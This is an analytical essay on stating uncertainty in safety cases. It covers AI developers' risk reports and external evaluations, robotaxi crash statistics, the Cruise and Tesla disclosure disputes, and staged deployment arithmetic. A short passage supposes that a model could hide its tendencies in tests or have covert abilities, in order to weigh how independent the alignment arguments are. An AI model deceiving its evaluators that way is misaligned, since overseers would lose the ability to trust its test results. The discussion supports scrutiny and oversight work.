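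Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" in July, then raised the rating to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. To its credit, it explained that the change reflected "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". But the rating combines residual risk with remaining uncertainty, so a reader who saw only the change would probably think that the new models were more dangerous, when Anthropic was saying that it knew less than it had thought.

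### How two developers word their doubts

Two developers' documents from September 2026 describe what they don't know in very different ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes claims about one finished model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out what a developer should show before continuing to train any frontier model with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

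| Anthropic's claim about Opus 5.5 | How it expresses confidence | What METR's check covered |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment will not cause catastrophic harm | The risk is "low" | Nothing on alignment |
| The model does not greatly speed up AI development | Internal measures show no sustained doubling of pace | Ability on difficult, long AI research tasks |
| It cannot do enough to help create novel chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats it as below the threshold, because several weaknesses remain | Nothing |
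| It cannot develop novel forms of cyberattack | "No indication" that it can | Nothing |

The claim about weapons is the easiest to examine because Anthropic gives a testable reason for it. Anthropic had found weaknesses in an earlier model that it considered disqualifying, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. By contrast, a developer could report "no indication" after searching for a year or for an afternoon. Anthropic similarly says that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). To judge statements like these, readers need to know how many attempts were made, how skilled the people making them were and how much time they had.

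The Risk Report goes further and grades its supporting claims. Its third claim is that unknown severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular processes used to train these models make it somewhat unlikely.
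- The assessment of the models' alignment makes it unlikely.

Whether these four arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that an assessor who started at even odds would reach these probabilities from a single argument. If the arguments are independent, multiplying the odds gives a probability of about 0.6%. But a model that hides its tendencies in tests could mislead the assessors of both earlier models and this one. If the first and fourth arguments share that weakness so completely that they count as one, the probability rises to about 3%. If all four share it that completely, the probability is 15%, which is only "unlikely". Because Anthropic published more than the overall grade, a reviewer can ask which of these cases is closest to its view.

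Anthropic also deserves some credit for naming limitations. Besides evaluation awareness and sudden changes with scale, the Risk Report notes that models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company had broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and that the testing "still has limits". Adding scenarios after each incident is worthwhile, but it only addresses problems that a fleet has already encountered.

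OpenAI's document does not claim that any particular model is safe, so it has no confidence level to report. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but deliberately exclude internal and external deployment, which leaves a large gap.

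In OpenAI's training safety guidelines, the most useful idea for reporting uncertainty is a written dissent. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says that another team member looks for flaws in the finished safety case and writes a separate risk assessment, to which the training team must respond. If the team puts the chance of a serious incident at 1 in 10,000 and the dissenter puts it at 1 in 100, the leaders who approve the run can see that the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100. Each of those leaders can veto the run. A defeater, meaning a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, triggers a plan to pause all related training. Most documents don't attach practical consequences like this to a defeater.

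The guidelines include a heading on the completeness of residual risk. Thezvi worries that they follow a pattern in which developers address the risks on a list and may miss others. He thinks fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI made a similar point about its present methods in November, writing that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

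### Who checked

Anthropic writes that external testing of Opus 5.5 "produced findings consistent with" its conclusion about AI research. METR (2026) describes a narrower exercise, in which METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Findings from five tasks can be consistent with several conclusions besides Anthropic's, so readers should give the phrase little weight when it appears without this description.

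It also matters who controls the wording. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That warning is a good model for other testers because readers can see from it how a less favourable result might have been kept from them.

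In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models from inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces Apollo's terms, which are unusually detailed about missing evidence. Apollo will publish the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

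Critics say the access is too limited to find what the developer has missed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Four months with selected documents should reveal more than ten days with a model, but employees often know which questions an outsider has failed to ask.

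### A borrowed term

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" from safety engineering without much of the method. Their main complaint is that engineers begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired, while much of the AI literature asks whether a finished model is safe to release and answers that the tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument.

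A safety case that rests on tests of the finished model is only as reliable as those tests. If the model recognised that it was being tested, little else supports the claim that the system is safe. A case that also records how developers filtered the training data and what they changed when a problem appeared includes evidence that the model could not have influenced by behaving well in the final tests.

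They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template uses evidence to directly support the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two, so a reader can challenge only the data. They propose instead to identify each hazard, reduce it, record the remaining risk and name a risk owner to decide whether to accept it. For example, developers cannot remove all knowledge relevant to making weapons from the training data, so they would train the system to refuse dangerous requests, then add further safeguards because that training is imperfect.

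One reply is that AI is too unpredictable for methods designed for aircraft and reactors, which is roughly why OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier models, and they acknowledge that the tests in the existing literature are rigorous. But developers can keep a hazard log and name a risk owner even if AI is unpredictable. OpenAI's guidelines also partly address the complaint about timing, since they call for the safety argument before training starts or continues.

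Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The lack of empirical evidence that safety cases work in older industries supports his view. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Their worked example does not settle the dispute, because it shows where the evidence on deception and weapons would go, but the results are still marked "X%".

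## Writing the uncertainty statement and opening it to review

The people who decide whether a fleet is safe enough will rarely read its whole safety case. They need a page that states the conclusion and the limits of the evidence for it. In HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), a report for Britain's transport department, engineers expect a safety argument to end with a level of statistical confidence that the risk is reasonable. Regulators and insurers then judge whether that confidence is high enough, which they can't do if the author has left out the doubts.

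### A statement for the example fleet

An uncertainty statement has seven parts. For the example fleet, they come to about 200 words.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Over the next twelve months, on the streets of its present city and with its current software, the fleet will have fewer than 2.0 police-recorded injury crashes per million miles, the human benchmark. |
| Estimate | In 20 million driverless miles it had 12 known injury crashes, or 0.60 per million (95% range: 0.31 to 1.05). |
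| Worst plausible reading of the data gaps | Five more crash records do not show whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all five, the rate is 0.85 (0.50 to 1.36). |
| Conditions without enough evidence | At night in rain, one injury crash in 0.4 million miles is too little to tell whether the fleet beats human drivers. It has never driven on freeways, and the claim excludes them. |
| Untested assumptions | The fleet has had no deaths, but has driven too little to show a death rate below the human 1.2 per 100 million miles. The estimate of 0.36 assumes its injury crashes are as deadly as human drivers'. |
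| What would change the conclusion | Evidence of 28 or more injury crashes in the same miles, or new software that drives differently. |
| Withheld | Camera footage, to protect the people in it, and software design, a trade secret. The regulator and an independent assessor have seen both. |

The worst plausible reading covers only the gaps that the operator knows about. The operator could also have missed some crashes altogether, and nobody can say how many. Given the figure of 28, a reader can ask whether the operator might have overlooked 11 injury crashes beyond the five uncertain ones.

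The phrase "new software that drives differently" is too vague to enforce, so the full safety case should define it, for example as any change to how the cars detect objects or plan their path. The statement gives no overall confidence figure because one would hide how little the operator knows about wet nights.

Authors will probably be most tempted to drop the last row. Without it, a reader who finds no crash footage can't tell whether the operator has none or is withholding it.

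### The same facts in a misleading version

The operator could instead announce "70% fewer injury crashes, no deaths in 20 million miles". Both halves are true.

| What the announcement omits | What the omission hides |
|---|---|
| The range around the injury rate | The reduction could be as small as 48% |
| The five crashes with unknown injuries | If they all hurt someone, it could be as small as 32% |
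| Human deaths over the same distance | A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 79% chance of no deaths |
| Driving at night in rain | The observed injury rate there is 2.5 per million miles, above the benchmark |
| Road type | The fleet has no record on freeways, where the operator plans to drive next year |
| The source of the benchmark | Readers can't check whether it suits these streets |
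| The software version | Readers can't tell how many of the miles the current software drove |

The missing road type matters most to a board approving next year's plan, because the board may apply the 70% figure to freeways. The line about deaths is probably the most misleading to the public, because it is hardly evidence of anything yet sounds like the better half of the record.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal accused Tesla of similar selectiveness in a letter to NHTSA that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June. The letter is about Full Self-Driving, a system in customers' cars that still requires an attentive driver. Tesla's leaders had reportedly called it "10x safer" than human driving and claimed "85% less crashes". The senators object to four choices behind such figures:

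- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many modern safety features.
- It counted a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds.
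- It relied on cars to transmit their own crash data, which a badly damaged car may be unable to do.

The first choice could make equally safe cars look very different. Suppose two equally safe groups of cars each have 1 airbag crash and 3 tow crashes per million miles. Comparing the airbag crashes of the first group with the tow crashes of the second makes the first look 67% safer. Under the five-second rule, if a driver notices trouble, takes over and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla would leave that crash out, although the software may have caused it.

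All four choices tend to make the software look safer. The senators rely heavily on a Reuters investigation and don't estimate how much each choice changed the result. Their letter is a good reason to distrust Tesla's comparison, but it doesn't establish whether the software is safer than a human driver.

### Who should see what

Different readers need different amounts of detail, and some of the detail is private or commercially sensitive.

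| Document | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety case | The operator's safety board, the independent assessor, and the regulator on request | The whole argument, the evidence and the doubt register |
| Summary report | The regulator and insurers | The argument, the main evidence and every open doubt that could change the conclusion |
| Public version | Anyone | The uncertainty statement, a list of crashes, and the miles and crashes in each condition |

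The HORIBA MIRA report recommends that regulators normally receive summaries, because a full safety case may be impractical to scrutinise. The manufacturer would submit a summary about the vehicle, and the operator would submit another about the places where it will run. The report opposes letting a developer test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then carry passengers in Milton Keynes.

A summary can leave out most of the evidence, since the regulator can ask for it, but it should include every open doubt that could change the conclusion, because the regulator can't ask about doubts it doesn't know exist.

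British guidance on public versions does not follow this rule. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), written for reviewers of safety cases for self-driving vehicle trials, recommends a short public document in plain English. It suggests including an overview of the trial, a description of the vehicle and test area, contact details, and reassurance that the operator can manage the trial safely. The list omits the remaining risks and what the evidence fails to cover. A document written to reassure is likely to resemble the misleading announcement more than the uncertainty statement.

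### What an independent assessor does

Wagner (2026) writes in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* that researchers have put considerable effort into building safety cases for autonomous vehicles and much less into evaluating them. Wagner proposes a three-stage method that includes checking the argument by tracing it to safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case. The assessor then examines the quality of the evidence supporting the argument.

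Checking the argument before the data saves work. If the example fleet's operator has no argument that next year's driving will resemble last year's, even a perfect crash log can't supply one. A reviewed safety case helps the assessor notice a missing step, but it can't reveal a hazard that its authors also overlooked.

Wagner has used the method on safety cases from several developers, who could improve them during development, when criticism is easier to act on. But an assessor who has spent a year helping to improve a safety case may be reluctant to reject it, so someone else should probably make the final assessment.

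To check the evidence, the assessor should go back to the original records. In the example fleet, the assessor would recount the 12 injury crashes from the crash reports, check the mileage against odometers, recalculate the ranges and read a sample of the crashes that the operator marked as harmless.

The assessor should choose that sample. Suppose the operator has 300 crash records marked as harmless, but someone was hurt in 10 of the crashes. An assessor who picks 50 records at random has about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the 10, but if the operator picks the 50, the chance could be zero.

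The last step is to compare the uncertainty statement with the doubt register. For example, if the register has an open doubt about wet nights and the statement doesn't mention it, the author has to explain why.

The British guidance is much less demanding. Zenzic describes a reviewer as anyone with an interest in the trial's safety, such as a landowner, an insurer or a highway authority. The reviewer makes a "high-level check", need not be an expert in the technology, and accepts the safety case without certifying it. The organisation running the trial remains responsible for the safety case's accuracy. The reviewer should be independent where practicable. If the two organisations work together on other projects, the reviewing organisation should assign someone who isn't involved in them.

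A light check makes sense for most trials because a safety driver at the wheel is the main control on risk. When nobody is in the vehicle to take over, Zenzic asks for more detailed evidence about the system and suggests that reviewers may need outside specialists. The guidance covers only research trials, so it would be a weak basis for approving the example fleet.

For a full assessment, the assessor needs access to raw records, the whole doubt register (including closed entries), and the engineers who raised the doubts. The assessor also needs the right to publish a disagreement. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI includes something close to this right.

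### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering review found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which its programmed response was to pull over.

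Cruise's first public account described the other driver's role and the robotaxi's hard braking but left out the dragging. The next day, Cruise staff met regulators and city officials. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, later commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, published in January 2024, found that the staff had planned to play a full video instead of describing what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

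Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its reasons included misrepresentation of safety information, and it said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operation nationwide. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

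The penalties came to about $2.1 million, much less than the cost of losing the permits. Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the software, but it had a harder time answering the regulators' other question about what else it might have left out.

An author should put the worst known fact in a sentence of its own. Cruise's staff apparently thought playing the video was enough disclosure, but a viewer may miss the important moment or never reach it. Readers can likewise miss a fact in an appendix or a spreadsheet.

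### Tesla's crash narratives

Tesla gave NHTSA its accounts of robotaxi crashes but kept them from the public by marking them confidential. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to do this for every crash, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports. Outsiders could see the number of crashes and roughly what the cars had hit, but not how the crashes happened.

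In February 2026, Fortune (2026) repeated an estimate by the car news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. Electrek called the difference "a fundamental performance gap". Three months later, Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi reports, which covered July 2025 to March 2026.

| What happened | Crashes |
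|---|---|
| Another road user hit the robotaxi | 8 |
| The robotaxi hit an object or a parked vehicle while the software was driving | 6 |
| The robotaxi hit an object while a remote operator was driving | 2 |
| A dog ran into the robotaxi's path | 1 |

Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. That seems right, since other road users hit the robotaxi in 8 of the 17 crashes and a remote operator was driving in 2 more. Five times, another road user ran into the back of a Tesla that had stopped or was creeping forward. In the other crashes, the software was driving when robotaxis clipped a trailer hitch and a tow truck, drove into a metal chain, backed into a pole and hit a curb twice, once after a puncture. All of these accounts come from Tesla.

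The narratives add useful detail, but they don't show that the February comparison was wrong by a factor of two. Human crash rates normally include crashes in which someone else hit the driver, so removing the eight such crashes from Tesla's count alone would make the comparison unfair in Tesla's favor. A better correction would compare crashes of similar severity, because the robotaxi count includes a 1 mph bump that many human drivers would never report.

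The narratives also revealed a hazard that was not visible in the rest of the data. In July 2025, a remote operator took over a robotaxi that would not move, drove it over a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Someone suffered a minor injury. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Remote staff at other companies typically advise the software rather than drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

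A search for remote drivers in the public data would have found neither crash, because Tesla had left the field for operator type blank or listed someone in the vehicle. Electrek (2026) reported in July that Tesla first entered "Remote" after a later crash in Houston. Tesla had filed 22 reports by then. Because Tesla had not filled in the field properly for the two earlier crashes, readers had to learn about the remote drivers from the narratives. Two crashes are too few to tell whether remote driving is more dangerous than the software, but they are enough to justify an entry in a doubt register.

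Tesla's disclosure covered its robotaxis. In June, the senators complained that Tesla was still redacting details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving in customers' cars.

### Tesla's reasons for withholding

Tesla gave its reasons for seeking confidentiality in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter about another NHTSA inquiry. Its main argument was that rivals could learn how its software works, what data its cars collect and how it investigates incidents, and could then improve their own products without doing the same work. Tesla also argued that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand, that NHTSA had long treated such material as confidential, and that vehicle identification numbers could be used to identify people. It asked for permanent confidentiality.

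In March 2026, Tesla made a similar request about data on eight reported crashes. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) repeats much of the earlier letter word for word, so readers learn little about why these particular data would help a competitor.

When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for crash records, Tesla opposed their release because rivals could use them to judge how well each version of its software worked, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. This is plausible, but a safety reviewer also needs to know how well each version worked.

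*Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge accepted part of the argument. Crash narratives and Tesla's hardware and software versions could stay confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. But NHTSA had not shown that releasing data about the operating domain would cause any harm.

Tesla published the 17 robotaxi narratives about a month after that ruling was reported, so it evidently considered the harm from releasing them acceptable. Accounts of other crashes may reveal more about the software, but the release is still a reason to question requests to keep all of a company's narratives confidential.

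### The Cybercab answers

The Cybercab is a two-seat Tesla robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in it in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. NHTSA says in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it will examine the data behind Tesla's certification and how much Tesla relied on its own decisions that some standards don't apply to the car.

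NHTSA then sent Tesla an order with 21 requests. One was about a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*, the agency also asked about the fleet's size, the cities where it operates, and its speed and road limits. If Tesla failed to answer fully, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million.

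Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. The public version of its answer is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Tesla does not explain there why the number of cars or the list of cities should be secret.

UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that the only substantive public document is a 30-page guide for emergency crews. The guide gives a rough operating domain of city streets, rural roads and highways, by day and night, in moderate rain, fog or snow, but doesn't explain how Tesla certified the brakes or mirrors. NHTSA's chief counsel can accept Tesla's request for confidentiality or demand a public version. The agency has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

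The penalties apply only if Tesla fails to answer the regulator, so it can comply fully without telling the public anything. In June 2025, it had also marked as confidential all its answers about the launch of its Texas robotaxi service. NHTSA responded that federal law restricts its release of information that companies label confidential, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

A confidentiality request that covers a whole document can keep all of it from the public while the agency decides. In *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), a memo from another Tesla investigation, NHTSA explains that no public version exists because Tesla's request covers the entire response. Delay doesn't cancel such a request either. In a case summarised in the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), a judge rejected the argument that Tesla's requests had expired because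 NHTSA took more than 20 days to grant them.

A better rule would require companies to give a reason for each item they withhold. A company could then keep a braking algorithm secret but would need a separate reason to withhold the number of cars.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies can reasonably withhold trade secrets such as source code, sensor designs and details of how the software makes decisions, but trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold counts such as how many miles a fleet has driven in the rain. Most of the uncertainty statement consists of counts, which companies can publish while regulators and assessors read the sensitive parts in confidence.

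Confidential access has limits, though. Cruise's regulators were entitled to the facts and still did not get them promptly. NHTSA had Tesla's narratives all along, but independent researchers could not search them for patterns the agency might have missed. The more a company withholds from the public, the more staff and expertise its regulator needs to check the company without outside help.

Operators also worry that the doubts they write down will be used against them in lawsuits. If one of the example fleet's cars hits a pedestrian on a wet night, the pedestrian's lawyer will want to quote the register entry about cameras missing people in the dark. The worry is partly justified, because an operator that writes down fewer doubts gives the lawyer less to quote. But the entry also records what the operator did about the doubt, and if the operator did nothing and kept the cars on the road,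 the lawyer's criticism would be fair.

Another worry is that the public will misread the figures. Withholding context can make this worse, as the February estimate of Tesla's crash rate shows. Electrek thinks Tesla's reputation would be significantly different if the narratives had been public from the start.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the true number could be higher or lower reduced trust more.

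Words can also mislead readers about how confident an author is. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers took phrases such as "very likely" to mean less certainty than the panel intended, and came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words. Neither study was about crashes, and people may react differently to a risk they face as passengers. Still, both suggest that "0.60, with a range of 0.31 to 1.05" is better than "0.60, though this is uncertain".

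The hardest problem is that candour can put a firm at a disadvantage. Suppose two operators have identical records over 20 million miles, with 12 known injury crashes and 5 crashes with unknown injury outcomes. One reports that its injury crash rate could be as high as 0.85 per million miles, and the other reports only 0.60. A city choosing between them may prefer the second.

A common format would remove much of this advantage. If every operator had to report its unknown records, and the regulator counted each as an injury until the operator showed otherwise, both operators would start at 0.85. Only the operator that phoned its passengers could then lower its figure. The senators want NHTSA to require operators to report mileage, fleet size, crash severity, road type, operating conditions and the method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA has resisted requests for mileage because it uses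 the reports to find defects, so a common format may need a separate programme.

Regulators can also protect people who report problems in good faith. American aviation has had such a scheme since the 1970s. Pilots and others send reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

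A similar rule for robotaxis could reduce the penalty for a late or mistaken crash report if the operator found the error and corrected it promptly. It should not protect an operator that knows its car dragged someone and leaves that out of the report.

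## Deciding whether to deploy more widely

The example fleet has driven 20 million miles so far, and its operator wants to drive 200 million next year. If the safety board approves the plan, the crash rates will be as uncertain as before, but they will apply to ten times as many miles.

| Outcome over 200 million miles | At the fleet's estimated rate | At the top of its 95% range | At the human benchmark |
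|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 120 | 210 | 400 |
| Deaths | 0.7, if its injury crashes are as deadly as human drivers' | 30 | 2.4 |

None of these figures applies to freeways. If a quarter of next year's miles were on freeways, the record could not be used to predict safety on those 50 million miles.

### How doubt grows with the fleet

The uncertainty about injuries seems tolerable for a fleet of any size that drives on similar streets, because even 210 injury crashes would be about half the human number. Whether the uncertainty about deaths is tolerable depends on how far the fleet drives. The highest death rate consistent with the record would mean 0.3 deaths over another 2 million miles and 30 deaths over 200 million. A board might accept the risk over 2 million miles in order to learn more.

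A larger fleet also does more harm before the operator can react. Suppose the true rate is 15 deaths per 100 million miles, the top of the range, and the operator takes two months after the first death to investigate and decide what to do. At 20 million miles a year, the first death would come after about four months on average, and the operator could expect another 0.5 deaths during those two months. At 200 million miles a year, the first death would come after about 12 days on average, and the operator could expect five more.

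A board can also underestimate the risk by assuming that the safety case is right. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that risk assessments should include the chance that the safety argument is wrong, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Suppose the board is 90% confident that the fleet's rate is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5. The expected number of deaths over 200 million miles is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.7. More than half of that comes from the higher rate, which the board would miss if it looked only at its best estimate of 0.8 deaths.

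### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | There is no evidence about a serious hazard, or there is a known fault | Driverless freeway miles |
| Permit with limits | The evidence supports some conditions and not others | City streets, with the cars off the road on wet nights until engineers have reviewed the crash |
| Permit in stages | More operation could settle the doubt before it did much harm | Many more miles in the present city |
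| Permit in full | Even the worst plausible rate would be acceptable at full scale | Nothing yet, because of the uncertainty about deaths |

The board can choose a different option for each part of the plan. For example, it could refuse driverless freeway trips but allow freeway tests with trained drivers. Limits also need their own evidence. If the board bans driving on wet nights, it needs evidence that the cars can finish a trip safely when rain starts partway through.

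Staged deployment works only if the board is free to refuse the next stage. An operator that has already bought thousands of cars and promised investors 200 million miles will find it expensive to stop at 60 million.

### Tying each stage to the record

Engineers have long deployed new systems on a small scale first and expanded if nothing went wrong. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the reasoning for a new aircraft type. Test flights cannot show that the type will be safe over its whole lifetime, but they may give enough confidence to fly a few aircraft for six months. Safe operation during those months then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six.

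Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how large each step can be, a method they call "confidence bootstrapping". Before any operation, the assessor states how confident they are that the system will never cause the kind of mishap in question. After a period without mishaps, the assessor uses the method to calculate how much more the system can operate with, say, 95% confidence of no mishap. This amount, the "confidence horizon", is a multiple of the operation so far.

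| Next stage, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | Prior confidence needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 | 77% | 88% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

The last row shows that past operation adds almost nothing to a prediction that reaches far beyond it, but it adds a useful amount for shorter stages. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor has 80% prior confidence and wants 90%, so each stage can be three times as long as all earlier operation. One test car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After those 13 car-months without a mishap, the nine cars can continue for about another 4.3 months.

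A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. With a multiple of five, one year of safe operation supports five more years if the fleet stays the same size, but only about 1.45 years if the operator has been adding cars at a steady rate and continues to. Speeding up production shortens the horizon further. For example, if a fleet of five vehicles runs for two years before the manufacturer starts adding ten a month, the horizon falls to 10 months. If the manufacturer instead adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. A board can therefore control risk through the speed of expansion as well as the fleet's final size.

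The method requires the vehicle and its use to stay the same, and a single mishap removes all the confidence gained. It also requires an initial belief that mishaps may be impossible, which is plausible for a truck with a simple safety monitor in a closed mine but not for a robotaxi in city traffic. Bishop and colleagues therefore think that, for cars on public roads, it suits only the early period, when a very low mishap rate has almost the same effect as a rate of zero.

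The example fleet is past that period. An assessor who is confident only that its death rate is at most 0.4 per 100 million miles can never use this method to promise more than an 85% chance of no deaths in the next 40 million miles, because that is the chance at a rate of 0.4. To promise 95%, the assessor would have to be confident that the rate is below about 0.13, roughly a ninth of the human benchmark.

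### A stage of 40 million miles

The board can still apply the principle by limiting each stage to twice the death-free miles already driven. The first stage would be 40 million miles. If nobody dies, the fleet will have 60 million death-free miles, and by the rule of three the upper bound on its death rate will fall from 15 per 100 million miles to 5.

| Stage | Miles in the stage | Upper bound afterwards, per 100 million miles | Deaths in the stage at the previous upper bound |
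|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 million | 5 | 6 |
| Second | 120 million | 1.7 | 6 |
| Third | 70 million | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The worst case for any one stage is six deaths instead of 30. That is still a lot, and the risk would be hard to defend if the miles were the only evidence. The board should approve the first stage only if component tests, simulation and the injury record make a rate near 15 very unlikely.

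Passing the first stage would provide little evidence about the fleet's death rate. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 62% chance of no deaths in 40 million miles, compared with 87% for a fleet at the estimated rate of 0.36 per 100 million miles. For deaths, the stage mainly guards against a fleet that is far worse than human drivers. It is a much better test of injuries, since the fleet would have about 24 injury crashes at its present rate and 80 at the human rate. With 24 injury crashes, the 95% range for the injury crash rate over all 60 million miles would narrow to 0.42 to 0.83 per million miles.

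The stage would leave two doubts unresolved. If wet nights still make up 2% of miles, the fleet would drive only 0.8 million of the 2 million wet-night miles that the doubt register requires. It would also gather no evidence about freeways unless the board approved a separate stage there. The fleet has no freeway miles to double, so the board would need evidence from elsewhere to justify the first freeway stage.

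At 200 million miles a year, the fleet would finish the stage in about ten weeks, before some passengers had filed insurance claims. The board should therefore set a minimum duration as well as a maximum mileage.

### What evidence carries over

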